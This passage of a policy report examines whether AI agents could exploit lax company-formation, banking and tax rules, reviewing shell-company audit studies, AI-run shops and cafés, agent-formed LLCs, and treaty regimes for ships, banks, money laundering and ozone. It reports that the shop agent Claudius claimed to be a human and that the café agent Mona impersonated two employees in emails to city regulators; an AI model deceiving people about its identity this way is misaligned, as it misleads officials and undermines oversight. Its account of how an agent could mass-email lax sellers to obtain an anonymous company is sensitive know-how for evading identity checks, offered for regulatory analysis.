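Passive companies can also be hard to trace. In Denmark and Great Britain, tax authorities could match true owners to only 60% of the passive companies that banks should report. If an AI-run company had no human owner, authorities would have no one to match it to.

An owner might be able to put an agent in charge of the reporting. In leaked data from a bank on the Isle of Man, the bank did not have to report 81% of the wealth belonging to residents of participating countries. That duty fell on funds, trust companies and other firms, some of which the clients controlled. An agent could run such a firm cheaply and file whatever the owner wanted. Parrinello proposes making banks report every account they hold, which would work equally well whether a person or an agent controlled the firm.

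Cryptocurrency is harder to cover this way. An agent that holds the keys to its own wallet may have no wallet provider to report it, so the authorities would have to wait until it used an exchange or paid a business that keeps records.

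## Controlled experiments with anonymous companies and AI-run businesses

An AI agent can use the gaps in bank reporting only if it can get a company and run it. Researchers have sent thousands of emails from invented customers to test whether people who sell companies insist on knowing who the buyer is. AI firms have given agents real shops to test how well they run a business. Nobody seems to have tested whether an agent would pick a jurisdiction for its lighter rules without being asked.

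### Buying a company without a passport

A shell company has no real business, but it can own assets and hold a bank account. Buying one online costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. International standards against money laundering require the firms that sell shell companies to identify the beneficial owner. *Global Shell Games*, a 2014 book by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, describes their 2010–11 experiment testing whether sellers comply.

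The researchers posed as 21 consultants from different countries and emailed 3,773 firms in more than 170 jurisdictions. Each email gave ordinary reasons for wanting a company, such as lower taxes and confidentiality, and asked which identity documents the seller needed. The researchers randomly varied the customer's nationality and other details, so that some customers looked much riskier than others. They counted a seller as compliant if it required a certified copy of photo identification, partly compliant if it accepted an uncertified copy, and non-compliant if it asked for no identification.

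*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 60% of the 7,146 emails got no answer. Of the 2,781 replies, 616 (22%) offered a company without any identification. Sellers also treated risky customers much like harmless ones.

Surprisingly, sellers in tax havens were more careful than those elsewhere. A customer would have had to email more than 25 of them, on average, to get one offer to form a company without identification, compared with about 10 sellers in OECD countries and 12 in developing countries. American sellers ignored 78% of the emails, but 274 of the 660 that replied would have formed a company for a customer they hadn't identified. Only 62 asked for identification, and the rest refused the business. Sellers in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada were especially lax.

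Findley and colleagues compared the emails with a record of the laws of 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015. In 2000 most havens had much weaker rules than rich countries, but by 2015, after heavy pressure from those countries, their rules were stricter on paper than those of most rich countries. Sellers tended to comply more where the law was stricter, although differences in law accounted for only 17% of the variation in compliance. The United States was the main exception, where sellers were much laxer than the law would suggest.

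This fits poorly with a simple theory of a race to the bottom, because the places with the most to gain from lax rules were the ones that tightened them. However, they did so under pressure from countries that held themselves to looser standards, as the United States has on bank reporting and the minimum tax. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), a later article from the same project, found that sellers in havens also responded to emails that invoked international law.

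An AI agent can send hundreds of emails for almost nothing, so the difference between 10 emails and 25 would matter little to it. If one seller in 25 makes an improper offer and sellers decide independently, an agent that sends 100 emails has a 98% chance of getting at least one such offer. It therefore needs only a few careless sellers, however careful the average seller is. But the experiment counted offers rather than completed purchases, and some sellers might have asked for a passport before taking the money.

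### A second round, and the banks

The team repeated the experiment in 2020–21 with about 5,400 emails. The share of emails that produced an improper offer rose from 8.7% to 10%, while the share of sellers asking for any identification fell from about 20% to 15%. Refusals also became more common. The two lists of sellers differed, so the apparent decline in compliance may not be real, but the results show no sign of improvement after a decade of new rules.

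Public registers of beneficial owners were a popular reform in that decade. Britain did not require proof for entries in its register at the time, and one entry listed an owner named Jesus Christ, with Heaven as his place of residence.

A company is of limited use without a bank account. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real shell companies and asked all the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. Some companies suggested corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked innocuous. Banks barely distinguished between them, if at all, even though the rules require closer checks on riskier customers. The amount of money on offer also made no difference. The researchers suggest that banks follow fixed routines regardless of who applies.

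A routine like that is bad at catching a money launderer with a passport, but it could still stop an agent without one. The agent would have to find one of the careless firms or a human willing to lend a name, as the nominee directors LoPucki describes already do for a living.

### What agents have done with a shop

The best-known test of an agent in business is Project Vend, in which the AI developer Anthropic let a version of its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom. The agent, called Claudius, was good at finding suppliers of unusual products. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that it also lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

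In the second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models and added shops in New York and London. The Decoder reports that the business became profitable, but the agent still made legal errors and remained easy to manipulate. Reporters from The Wall Street Journal got a similar machine to give away its entire stock.

Andon Labs, the start-up that helped to build these machines, then opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, in April 2026, run by an AI agent called Luna. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a company card, an internet connection and the task of starting a profitable shop. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired the staff.

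Luna hasn't done well at making a profit. By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, and sales fell far short of covering the cost of running the AI model, according to an SFGate article excerpted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. The clerk called Luna a "decent manager" but said it was almost as if he ran the shop himself.

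Luna also had trouble applying its own rules. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. An agent with this weakness could easily miss a filing deadline in the country where its company is registered, and keeping up with the laws of several countries would be harder still.

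Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. Euronews (2026) reports that Mona obtained permits, found suppliers and recruited staff. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. The café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

Mona's dealings with officials are more relevant to regulation. Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that the agent could apply for outdoor seating because the police website did not require BankID, Sweden's electronic identification. Mona attached its own sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision. PYMNTS reports that Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. At least in this case, a login that required a real person's identity would have been a bigger obstacle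 than the form.

These results are a poor guide to what the best agents could do in late 2026. Claudius began on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Luna was still running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August. A photograph published with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that Luna had moved to the much newer Claude Fable 5.2 by December. The losses are still relevant to the fear of companies with no human owner, because a business that cannot pay for its own computing power needs someone to keep funding it, and a government can regulate that person.

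### Where a person was still necessary

Registering a company is easier for an agent than running a shop. Meow, an American financial technology firm, has let agents open business bank accounts since April 2026. Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude* describes an agent filing the papers for a Delaware LLC and applying for a tax number. After giving the instructions, the founder only has to complete an identity check on a phone, using a social security number, a driving licence and a selfie. This is Meow's account of its own product, but the steps are ordinary online filings that an agent should be able to manage.

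| Step | What the agent did | What people or an existing company did |
|---|---|---|
| Shop lease, San Francisco | Ran the shop | Andon Labs signed the lease |
| Hiring, San Francisco | Chose the staff | Andon Labs became their legal employer |
| Dismissal, San Francisco | Recommended it | Andon Labs prompted, reviewed and carried it out |
| Seating permit, Stockholm | Applied online | Police reviewed the application |
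| LLC and tax number, Meow | Filed both applications | The owner chose the state and proved their identity |
| Bank account, Meow | Applied for the account | The owner proved their identity and, by default, approves payments |

Some of these human steps are only precautions. Andon Labs reviewed the dismissal because it does not want anyone's livelihood to depend on an AI's judgement alone. Meow's customers can change what their agents may do with money, according to Crawford's *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (2026). Owners who trusted their agents more, or cared less about the consequences, could drop much of this supervision.

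The others exist because someone must be legally responsible, and an agent cannot owe rent or employ a clerk. On the form for an American tax number, the applicant must name a "responsible party", who must be a human with their own taxpayer number, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026). A better model doesn't remove these requirements. Delaware's draft would let an agent be the legal manager of a company, but legislators had not introduced it by November 2026, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026).

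Once a human has passed the identity check, choosing a jurisdiction is almost trivial. Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* describes a procedure in which the owner answers four questions, including which state to use, and has a company about fifteen minutes later. Crawford adds that Meow accepts businesses from the Cayman Islands, the British Virgin Islands and Panama. An owner who is willing to be identified can therefore already combine an agent, an offshore company and an American payment account.

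### Finding gaps in tax law

To shop for favorable laws on its own, an agent would also have to read statutes well enough to see what it could gain. Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme have tested language models on this for several years. For *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023), they wrote simple artificial statutes that GPT-3 could not have seen in training. The model did badly even on straightforward questions about these statutes.

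Two years later, the same researchers set a much harder test in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025). They asked newer models to check strategies for reducing American taxes, fill in missing steps and devise complete strategies. The researchers considered one of the models' strategies entirely new.

One discovery doesn't show how often a model would succeed, and a strategy that works on paper may fail in court. But models have improved considerably since, so the result is better read as a minimum for what they can do now. The researchers hope that tax authorities will use the same method to find and close gaps. Whether this helps governments or taxpayers more may depend on how quickly legislators act, since a company can use a gap as soon as its agent finds one.

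The test covered only American tax law. Choosing between countries is a different task because the agent must compare several legal systems, work out which rules would still apply after a move, and decide whether the saving is worth the cost. A model that is good at finding gaps in American tax law might still overlook a market-access rule that makes the move pointless.

### Has an agent chosen its own jurisdiction?

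There appears to be no documented case of an agent moving or registering a business to get lighter rules without a human suggesting it. The shops could not have produced one because Anthropic put Claudius in its own offices and Andon Labs signed the leases in San Francisco and Stockholm. With Meow, the owner picks the state where the business is registered.

The closest case is an agent called Manfred. JBizNews reports that on 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a project that builds financial services for agents, announced that Manfred had formed a company in Ohio called Aineko LLC without any direct instruction. The agent also obtained a tax number. Claw Times adds that it opened a bank account and that no human told it what to do at any step.

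The story comes from the people promoting the product and leaves out the most important details. BlockEden.xyz points out that ClawBank had not explained who the responsible party was. If the tax form doesn't name a human, it is wrong. The reports also don't say who chose Ohio or why. The developer behind ClawBank has a company in Kent, Ohio, so Manfred was most likely registered there because its developer already did business in the state. Even if the agent chose the state itself, that would be regulatory arbitrage only if it did so because of Ohio's rules.

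Researchers could test this with the same random variation as the shell-company emails. They could give an agent a business plan, a profit target and a list of invented jurisdictions, without mentioning regulation in the instructions, and randomly vary which jurisdiction has the lightest rules and which has the lowest fees. An agent that often chose the lighter rules when fees were equal would be engaging in regulatory arbitrage, while one that followed the fees would just be saving money. The researchers could then add a rule that applies wherever the customers are, and test whether the agent takes into account that moving no longer helps.

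## Case histories of agreements on ships, banks, money laundering and ozone

Governments had to regulate businesses that could easily switch jurisdictions long before AI agents existed. A shipowner can change a ship's flag without moving the ship, and a bank can book a loan in another country. Several agreements meant to stop people from avoiding rules this way have lasted more than 30 years. Five questions help compare them: what the rule applies to, who enforces it, what outsiders lose, how anyone finds breaches, and what has weakened the agreement.

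### Ships and port inspections

A merchant ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it, and that country is responsible for enforcing safety standards on board. Many countries earn fees by registering ships for foreign owners. Their position is much like a tax haven's, because they collect the money while other countries' coasts bear most of the risk. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil.

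In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their own ports, a practice called port state control. The *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (Centre for International Law, 1982) requires inspectors to apply existing conventions on matters such as fire safety, pollution and working conditions, "without discrimination as to flag", and adds no safety standards of its own. Inspectors give no better treatment to ships registered in countries that never joined a convention, so an owner gains nothing in these ports by choosing such a country.

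Ports also compete for traffic, so if Rotterdam inspected strictly and Antwerp did not, some ships would go to Antwerp. The memorandum mentions this danger in its preamble and commits each authority to a minimum number of inspections a year, which makes it harder for a port to attract ships through lax inspection.

#### The inspection cycle and the lists

How often inspectors board a ship depends on its risk profile, which is based partly on its flag. The Danish Maritime Authority's *Inspection intervals* lists the intervals as six months for a high-risk ship, one year for a standard-risk ship and three years for a low-risk ship. Inspectors may board earlier, from the fifth month for a high-risk ship and the 24th for a low-risk ship, according to *The Inspection Regime on Paris MoU* (2018), a guide from the shipowners' association BIMCO. Over six years, a high-risk ship that calls regularly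 would have about 12 routine inspections, and a low-risk ship as few as two.

If inspectors find a serious hazard, they detain the ship until the owner removes the hazard or sends the ship to a repair yard. The owner pays for the inspection, and the ship stays detained during an appeal. Ports should also ban a ship after its third detention within three years if its flag is on the black list, or within two years if its flag is on the grey list. The first ban lasts at least three months and the second at least 12 months.

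A flag's place on these lists depends on how many of its ships inspectors have detained over three years. The members treat a detention rate of 7% as acceptable and allow for chance. A flag with N inspections goes on the black list if its detentions exceed

0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93).

It goes on the white list if they are below

0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93).

The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts 40 flags on the white list, 19 on the grey and 10 on the black. The white list includes Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Panama, the three flags with the most inspections, all of which accept foreign owners. Panama had 5,731 inspections between 2023 and 2025 and 338 detentions, below its white-list limit of 369. The Comoros had 254 inspections in the same period, which puts its black-list limit at 25 detentions, and it had 59.

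A ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag is on the white list and has gone through an international audit. Ships therefore spend longer in port if their registry lets standards slip, and a careful registry can attract shipowners by offering shorter stays. White-listed registries aren't necessarily strict, though. The average detention rate is about 4%, so a flag can be somewhat worse than average, as Panama is, and still make the list.

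#### Whether ships became safer

Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, studied 4,080 Swedish records from 1996 to 2001. In 874 cases where inspectors returned to the same ship, they reported 63% fewer deficiencies than at the previous inspection. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, because a ship inspected at an unusually bad moment will tend to look better next time. Comparing these ships with uninspected ones can't settle how much, because counting a ship's defects requires an inspection.

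Longer trends are mixed. The Paris members began targeting risky ships more closely in 2011. According to SWZ Maritime, a Dutch shipping magazine, inspections fell from about 24,000 in 2008 to 18,000 in 2017, while deficiencies fell from about 80,000 to 41,000. Deficiencies per inspection fell from 3.3 to 2.3, even though inspectors were concentrating on worse ships. But in 2025 inspectors found 51,797 deficiencies in 16,474 inspections, or 3.1 each. New rules on ballast water account for only about 3% of those deficiencies. The detention rate was 4.18%, compared with 3% to 3.9% in the four years before the pandemic, and Paris MoU could not trace the increase to any particular kind of defect.

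Other regions have copied the system with varying results. In the Black Sea, the detention rate reached 6.78% in 2025, the highest since 2007, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*.

#### Tankers with false flags

Port inspectors cannot check a ship that never enters a member's port. The Paris MoU warns of substandard ships that pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping. Many belong to the "shadow fleet", which carries oil for Russia and other countries under Western sanctions. Some of these ships claim a flag that no country has given them. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*, reports that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, had identified 587 falsely flagged ships by November 2026, up from 529 in April. Fraudsters run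 websites that pose as national ship registries, some for countries that have no international registry.

A falsely flagged ship has no nationality, and other countries' warships may check vessels they suspect of being stateless. On 1 December 2026 an EU naval force used this rule to board the tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it was stateless.

*Russian flag refuge* (2026), from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, credits detentions with cutting the number of falsely flagged ships in Russia's shadow fleet from 101 in October 2025 to 45 by the end of June 2026. (The IMO's rising total covers ships of all types and trades.) But not all the ships returned to reputable registries. Between January 2025 and June 2026, 107 vessels joined the Russian registry, 87% of them already under sanctions. Barbados and Palau had removed all sanctioned shadow-fleet ships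 under diplomatic pressure, and registrations in the Comoros collapsed after the EU and Britain sanctioned the company that runs its registry.

In Elsayyad and Konrad's model, the last haven is the most expensive to close. Here the last haven is Russia, a large state that has its own reasons to register the ships and to which fees hardly matter. A Russian flag is also genuine, so a navy can't board a ship flying it for being stateless.

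The owners of these tankers are mostly avoiding sanctions rather than fire-safety rules, and they can manage without Western ports because they have buyers elsewhere. Most shipowners need those ports, since a cargo for Hamburg has to arrive in or near Hamburg, and so the system has held for them.

### Banks and the Basel accords

A bank's capital is roughly the part of its funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Owners often prefer less of it, because borrowed money is cheaper. If one country requires less capital than another, its banks can lend at lower rates, and the other country's banks will ask their own regulator to require less too.

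The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed in 1988 that banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. An ordinary business loan counted in full and a home mortgage at half, so a loan of 100 needed capital of 8 and a mortgage of 100 needed 4. The accord is not a treaty, and each member writes it into its own law. But in 1987 the United States and Britain had agreed on a standard between themselves that they could impose on foreign banks in New York and London, which gave Japan and the other members good reason to settle on a common text.

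The rule applies to the whole banking group. The home supervisor counts the assets of foreign branches and subsidiaries, so a bank can't avoid the minimum by booking a loan offshore. The collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International in 1991 showed the danger of lacking such oversight. Its main legal entities were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, it ran much of its business from London, and no supervisor was responsible for all of it. The Committee responded in 1992 with standards that let a country turn away a foreign bank without a capable home supervisor. LoPucki's self-copying companies would raise the same problem of supervision.

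#### Lending to countries with lighter rules

Bank regulators control many things besides capital, and most of them still differ between countries. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, tested whether banks take advantage of these differences. They used three surveys of bank regulation and data on lending and investment by banks from 26 countries in 120 others between 1996 and 2007. For each pair of countries, they measured the yearly growth in the loans and investments that the first country's banks held in the second. Their model controls for distance, language, income, legal institutions and each country's lasting characteristics.

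Money tended to flow from strict countries to lenient ones. Inflows to the country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities could be expected to grow about 2.25 percentage points a year faster than inflows to the country with the most, a large difference given average growth of 2.9%. Banks were also more likely to open a branch or subsidiary in a country with lighter rules than their home country's.

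Houston and colleagues found that the effect was much stronger when the recipient country was rich and protected property and creditors. Lax rules alone were a poor way to attract money, because few banks want to lend where they can't collect. This fits the experience of company registries whose customers want reliable courts.

The study provides fairly clear evidence that the first test of a race to the bottom is met, although regulation might also respond to lending. The evidence suggests that the second test is not met, because most countries tightened their restrictions on banks' activities between 1999 and 2006. But written rules can be misleading. Before the 2008 crisis, banks moved loans into separate vehicles that escaped much of the capital requirement, and many could do this without changing country.

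Bank takeovers show a similar pattern. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, Karolyi and Taboada (2015) found that buyers in 916 cross-border deals tended to come from more strongly regulated countries than their targets did. They think not all such arbitrage is a cause for concern. A takeover can bring a loosely regulated bank under a stricter supervisor, the opposite of what people fear from a race to the bottom.

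#### The slow arrival of the latest standard

The Committee strengthened its standards after the 2008 crisis and published the final part of the package, known as Basel III, between 2017 and 2019. Members were supposed to apply it from January 2023. According to Risk & Compliance's *Basel III implementation and update on cryptoasset standard* (2024), in mid-2024 about two-thirds of members expected to have most of it in place that year, and the rest planned to follow in 2025. In March 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) reported that about 75% of members had implemented the standards or would do so shortly.

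The United States is the most important laggard. Its regulators issued new proposals on 19 March 2026, which Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* describes as a significant recalibration of a framework that had come to seem stricter than Basel required. The American delay had already led Britain, in January 2025, to postpone its version by a year, to January 2027, until American plans were clearer. The EU put off its rules on trading risk for a similar reason. These postponements are small, but they fit the second test, since governments held back a rule because a rival financial centre had not adopted it.

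The Committee reviews members' laws for breaches and publishes grades. In late 2025 it graded Britain's rules on stable funding and large exposures "largely compliant", one notch below the top, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). Such reviews lead to changes. *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*, published on Risk.net, reported that reviewers had found 98 flaws in national versions of Basel III and that governments had addressed most of them. But the Committee can't punish anyone. In 2014 it graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, and European banks kept their access to foreign markets.

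### Money laundering and the power of a list

The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It has no power to punish countries, yet small countries fear it. It publishes recommendations that require governments to criminalise money laundering and make banks identify their customers. Officials from other countries review each government's laws and how well they work. A country that does badly may go on the "grey list" while it corrects the problems. A much shorter "black list" covers the worst cases, such as Iran and North Korea, and members are supposed to take countermeasures against them.

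The political scientist Julia Morse explained in 2019 why even the grey list works. International banks treat a listing as a warning about risk, so they check payments from the country more closely and charge its banks more or close their accounts. Businesses there then press their government to get the country off the list. Morse calls this unofficial market enforcement. She found that listing led significantly more countries to pass laws against financing terrorism, although the FATF's recommendations are not legally binding.

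It is less clear how much money a listed country loses. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP, which seems very high. In an earlier study of interbank payments, Matthew Collin and two colleagues found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but they found limited evidence of an effect on trade. Listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, and the effects of these are hard to separate from the effect of the listing. A government may also act because it fears losses, even if they never happen.

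The FATF's grey list has included places that sell company registrations. The Cayman Islands were on it from 2021 to 2023 and the United Arab Emirates from 2022 to 2024. LoPucki had already found that both allowed a company to have no human owner or director. A haven depends on foreign banks accepting its customers' payments, so it can't easily ignore a listing that warns those banks about it.

#### Laws without results

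A country can satisfy reviewers by passing laws, which is easier than catching launderers. Jason Sharman, one of the researchers behind the shell-company experiment, argued in *The Money Laundry* (2011) that governments adopted anti-money-laundering policies largely because of outside pressure, and that there was little evidence the policies reduced crime. The experiment partly supports him, because many sellers ignored the rules. But sellers in havens took extra care, which suggests the pressure had some effect.

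Banks can also overreact. Refusing all customers from a poor country may cost less than checking each one, but it shuts out charities and migrants sending money home along with the launderers. Market enforcement offers these charities and migrants no appeals process.

#### American company ownership

The FATF has much less influence over the United States. In 2016 its reviewers gave the country a failing grade on the transparency of company ownership. The FATF did not put the United States on the grey list, and even if it had, banks could hardly have stopped dealing with the country.

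Congress eventually passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which from January 2024 required most small companies to tell the Treasury Department who owned or controlled them. The information went into a confidential database for law enforcement and some others. The FATF raised the American grade to "largely compliant" that year. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted domestic companies and the American owners of foreign ones. A Cayman Islands company registered to do business in Delaware must still report its foreign owners, but a company formed in Delaware reports nothing under the Act.

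The change helps anyone who wants to run an AI agent through an anonymous American company, but it doesn't look much like competition for incorporations. Governments can weaken a rule for domestic reasons even when nobody is threatening to leave, and the Treasury presented this change as relief for small American businesses, many of which had complained about the paperwork.

European rules loosened for another reason in 2022, when the European Court of Justice ruled that opening registers of beneficial owners to the general public interfered too much with privacy. The court struck down the requirement to do so, but authorities and banks kept their access.

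### Ozone and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation, and they do the same damage wherever someone releases them. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production and use by half. They later agreed to end both almost completely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

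A country that stayed out of the protocol might have expected to attract CFC factories from members. To discourage this, the protocol banned trade with non-members in CFCs, and later in products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Members also threatened to restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them, though they decided this was impractical.

The economist Scott Barrett argues that the trade ban grows stronger as membership grows. Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country 5 units, and the ban costs it 1 unit for every tenth of its trade that is with members. If members account for a fifth of its trade, the country stays out, because the ban costs it only 2. Once they account for more than half, it is better off joining, which raises the cost of staying out for the remaining non-members. The ban rarely has to be used once almost every country has joined.

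#### Paying poorer countries

The ban alone would have been hard on poor countries, which had used few CFCs and wanted refrigerators. In 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. If a factory in India could make foam with CFCs for $100 or with a substitute for $120, the fund could cover the $20 difference. It has paid out billions of dollars. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund was created. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

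The ban and the fund affected the same countries at about the same time, so nobody can say for certain how much each contributed. The fund was probably essential for China and India, which had made help with the costs a condition of joining.

#### CFC-11 from eastern China

The most serious known breach occurred in a country that had joined the agreement. Atmospheric levels of CFC-11, a gas manufacturers used to make foam, had been declining for years. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. Old refrigerators and buildings still leak the gas, but these leaks should have been shrinking, so somebody was probably making more of it, although every country had reported almost no production since 2010.

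Journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan, together with weather models, to trace much of the source to eastern China. They estimated that the region emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase. Most of eastern China's increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

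China inspected factories and tightened enforcement. Two studies published in 2021 found that by 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their earlier level and most of the global excess had disappeared. Illicit production had gone on for roughly six years. Researchers could not locate the source of the rest of the increase because many parts of the world were too far from the monitoring stations.

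Scientists could detect this breach without China's permission because the gas drifted across the border. An unlicensed copy of an AI agent leaves no such trace, so outsiders would have to look for its payments or its use of computing power. Private companies keep those records, and governments can see them only with legal authority.

### The four regimes compared

| | Ships | Banks | Money laundering | Ozone |
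|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule attaches to | A visit to a member's port | The whole banking group | Banks and other firms that handle money or form companies | Production, use and trade of listed chemicals |
| Who enforces it | Port inspectors | Home supervisors | National regulators and, unofficially, foreign banks | National governments |
| What outsiders lose | No exemption from inspection; bad ships lose port access | Perhaps permission to open branches abroad | Cheap, quick payments if they go on a list | Trade with members and money from the fund |
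| How anyone finds breaches | Inspectors board the ship | Other members review the rules | Officials from other countries review laws and results | Governments report, and scientists measure the air |
| What wore it down | False flags and ships that avoid members' ports | Delays by large members; loans moved outside the rules | Laws without enforcement; the American exemption | Secret production inside a member country |

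Ships and ozone are the clearest successes, at least for ordinary shipowners and CFC manufacturers. In both cases, members could act against outsiders without the outsiders' consent. A Liberian ship faced inspection in Rotterdam whether or not Liberia accepted the memorandum, and a country outside the protocol could not sell CFCs to members. Members enforced the rules through something businesses needed and could not easily replace, such as a port or a market. The FATF's lists have the same advantage because most banks need other banks to send payments abroad. The minimum tax and the exchange of bank information have it too, because their backers could tax profits or payments connected to their own countries.

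In the same two cases, people outside the regulated country could also check for breaches directly. Inspectors opened fire doors on ships, and scientists measured gas in the atmosphere. Peer reviews of banking and money-laundering rules rely more on documents and interviews, so a country can more easily pass them with a good law that nobody applies.

Control of market access and independent detection don't fully explain whether an agreement holds. Basel's members adopted most of its rules with little formal punishment, perhaps because banks and investors value a recognised standard. The FATF exerts strong pressure, but it is hard to show that this has reduced money laundering. The shadow fleet faces inspectors and warships and still delivers its oil, because some buyers are outside the agreement. The CFC-11 came from a country that had joined the ozone agreement and accepted its funding,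 so threats against non-members did not help.

Large countries can also depart from international standards at less risk than small ones. The United States delayed Basel III and stopped collecting most company-ownership reports without suffering the losses that a small country would have feared. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem because the United States wanted it. American officials had calculated that cutting CFCs would benefit their country more than it cost, even if no other country made cuts, mainly by preventing skin cancer. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support controls as it developed substitutes.

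### What famous successes leave out

Port inspection and the Montreal Protocol are often cited in discussions of international cooperation because they worked. Studying mainly successes can make a common feature seem decisive. Suppose that 80 of 100 agreements include a threat to cut off outsiders' market access, and that a quarter of agreements succeed whether or not they include it. Of the 25 successes, 20 would include the threat. Someone who studied only those 25 would probably credit the threat, although it made no difference.

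Shipping also provides a failed agreement to compare with port inspection. In 1986 governments negotiated a United Nations convention that would have required a real link between a ship and the country that registers it, but too few countries ratified it for it to come into force. Infomarine's *IMO approves new guidelines on ship registration* notes that there is still no binding international framework for registering ships, and the guidelines that the IMO's legal committee approved in April 2026 are voluntary. The convention depended on registries giving up income, while port inspection needed nothing from them. Since the ships, owners and period were much the same, the comparison supports attaching a rule to the port rather than to the registration, although it covers only one pair of agreements.

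George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in 1996 that governments often comply with agreements because they require little more than the governments would have done anyway. The American calculation about CFCs suggests that this was partly true of the Montreal Protocol, at least for the United States. A rule on AI agents that cost a country business and mainly protected foreigners would be a harder test of compliance.

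Studies of many treaties are less encouraging than the famous cases. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues combined the results of 224 studies and concluded that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. The only design choice they found that might improve other treaties was including enforcement mechanisms. That agrees with the history of ships and ozone, but governments may accept enforcement most readily when they already intend to comply.

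## How AI developers and governments have responded to unequal AI rules

Governments have regulated ships and banks for generations, but broad AI laws are only a few years old. The best-known, the European Union's AI Act, came into force in August 2024, and many of its duties don't apply yet. Some evidence already exists on the first two tests of a race to the bottom, which are whether AI developers move because of the rules and whether governments loosen the rules in response.

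### Whom the EU AI Act binds

*Regulating AI Agents* explains that the EU's AI Act covers any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act also covers systems outside the EU if people in the EU use their outputs. If the agent running the phone-charger shop advised customers in Lyon, the Act could apply even with the shop's company in the Cayman Islands and its servers in Texas.

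An agent can fall under the Act and still be subject to few obligations. Most obligations apply only to high-risk systems, which are safety components in certain products or are intended for one of eight listed areas, such as education. An agent that only sells chargers probably isn't high-risk. Mona, the agent that recruited staff for a café in Stockholm, might be, because the list includes employment. But the classification depends on what the provider intended the system to do, which is much harder to establish for a general agent that starts hiring because the café is busy than for a program that screens job applications.

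The Act is also based on the assumptions that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that developers, providers and users have clearly separate roles. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, neither assumption fits agents well, and the Act's human oversight requirements suit them badly because people deploy agents so they can supervise less. The Act does more to address agents' risks through its separate rules for general-purpose models, on which many agents run. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice sets out extensive measures for them to take against misuse.

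### What the 2026 amendments changed

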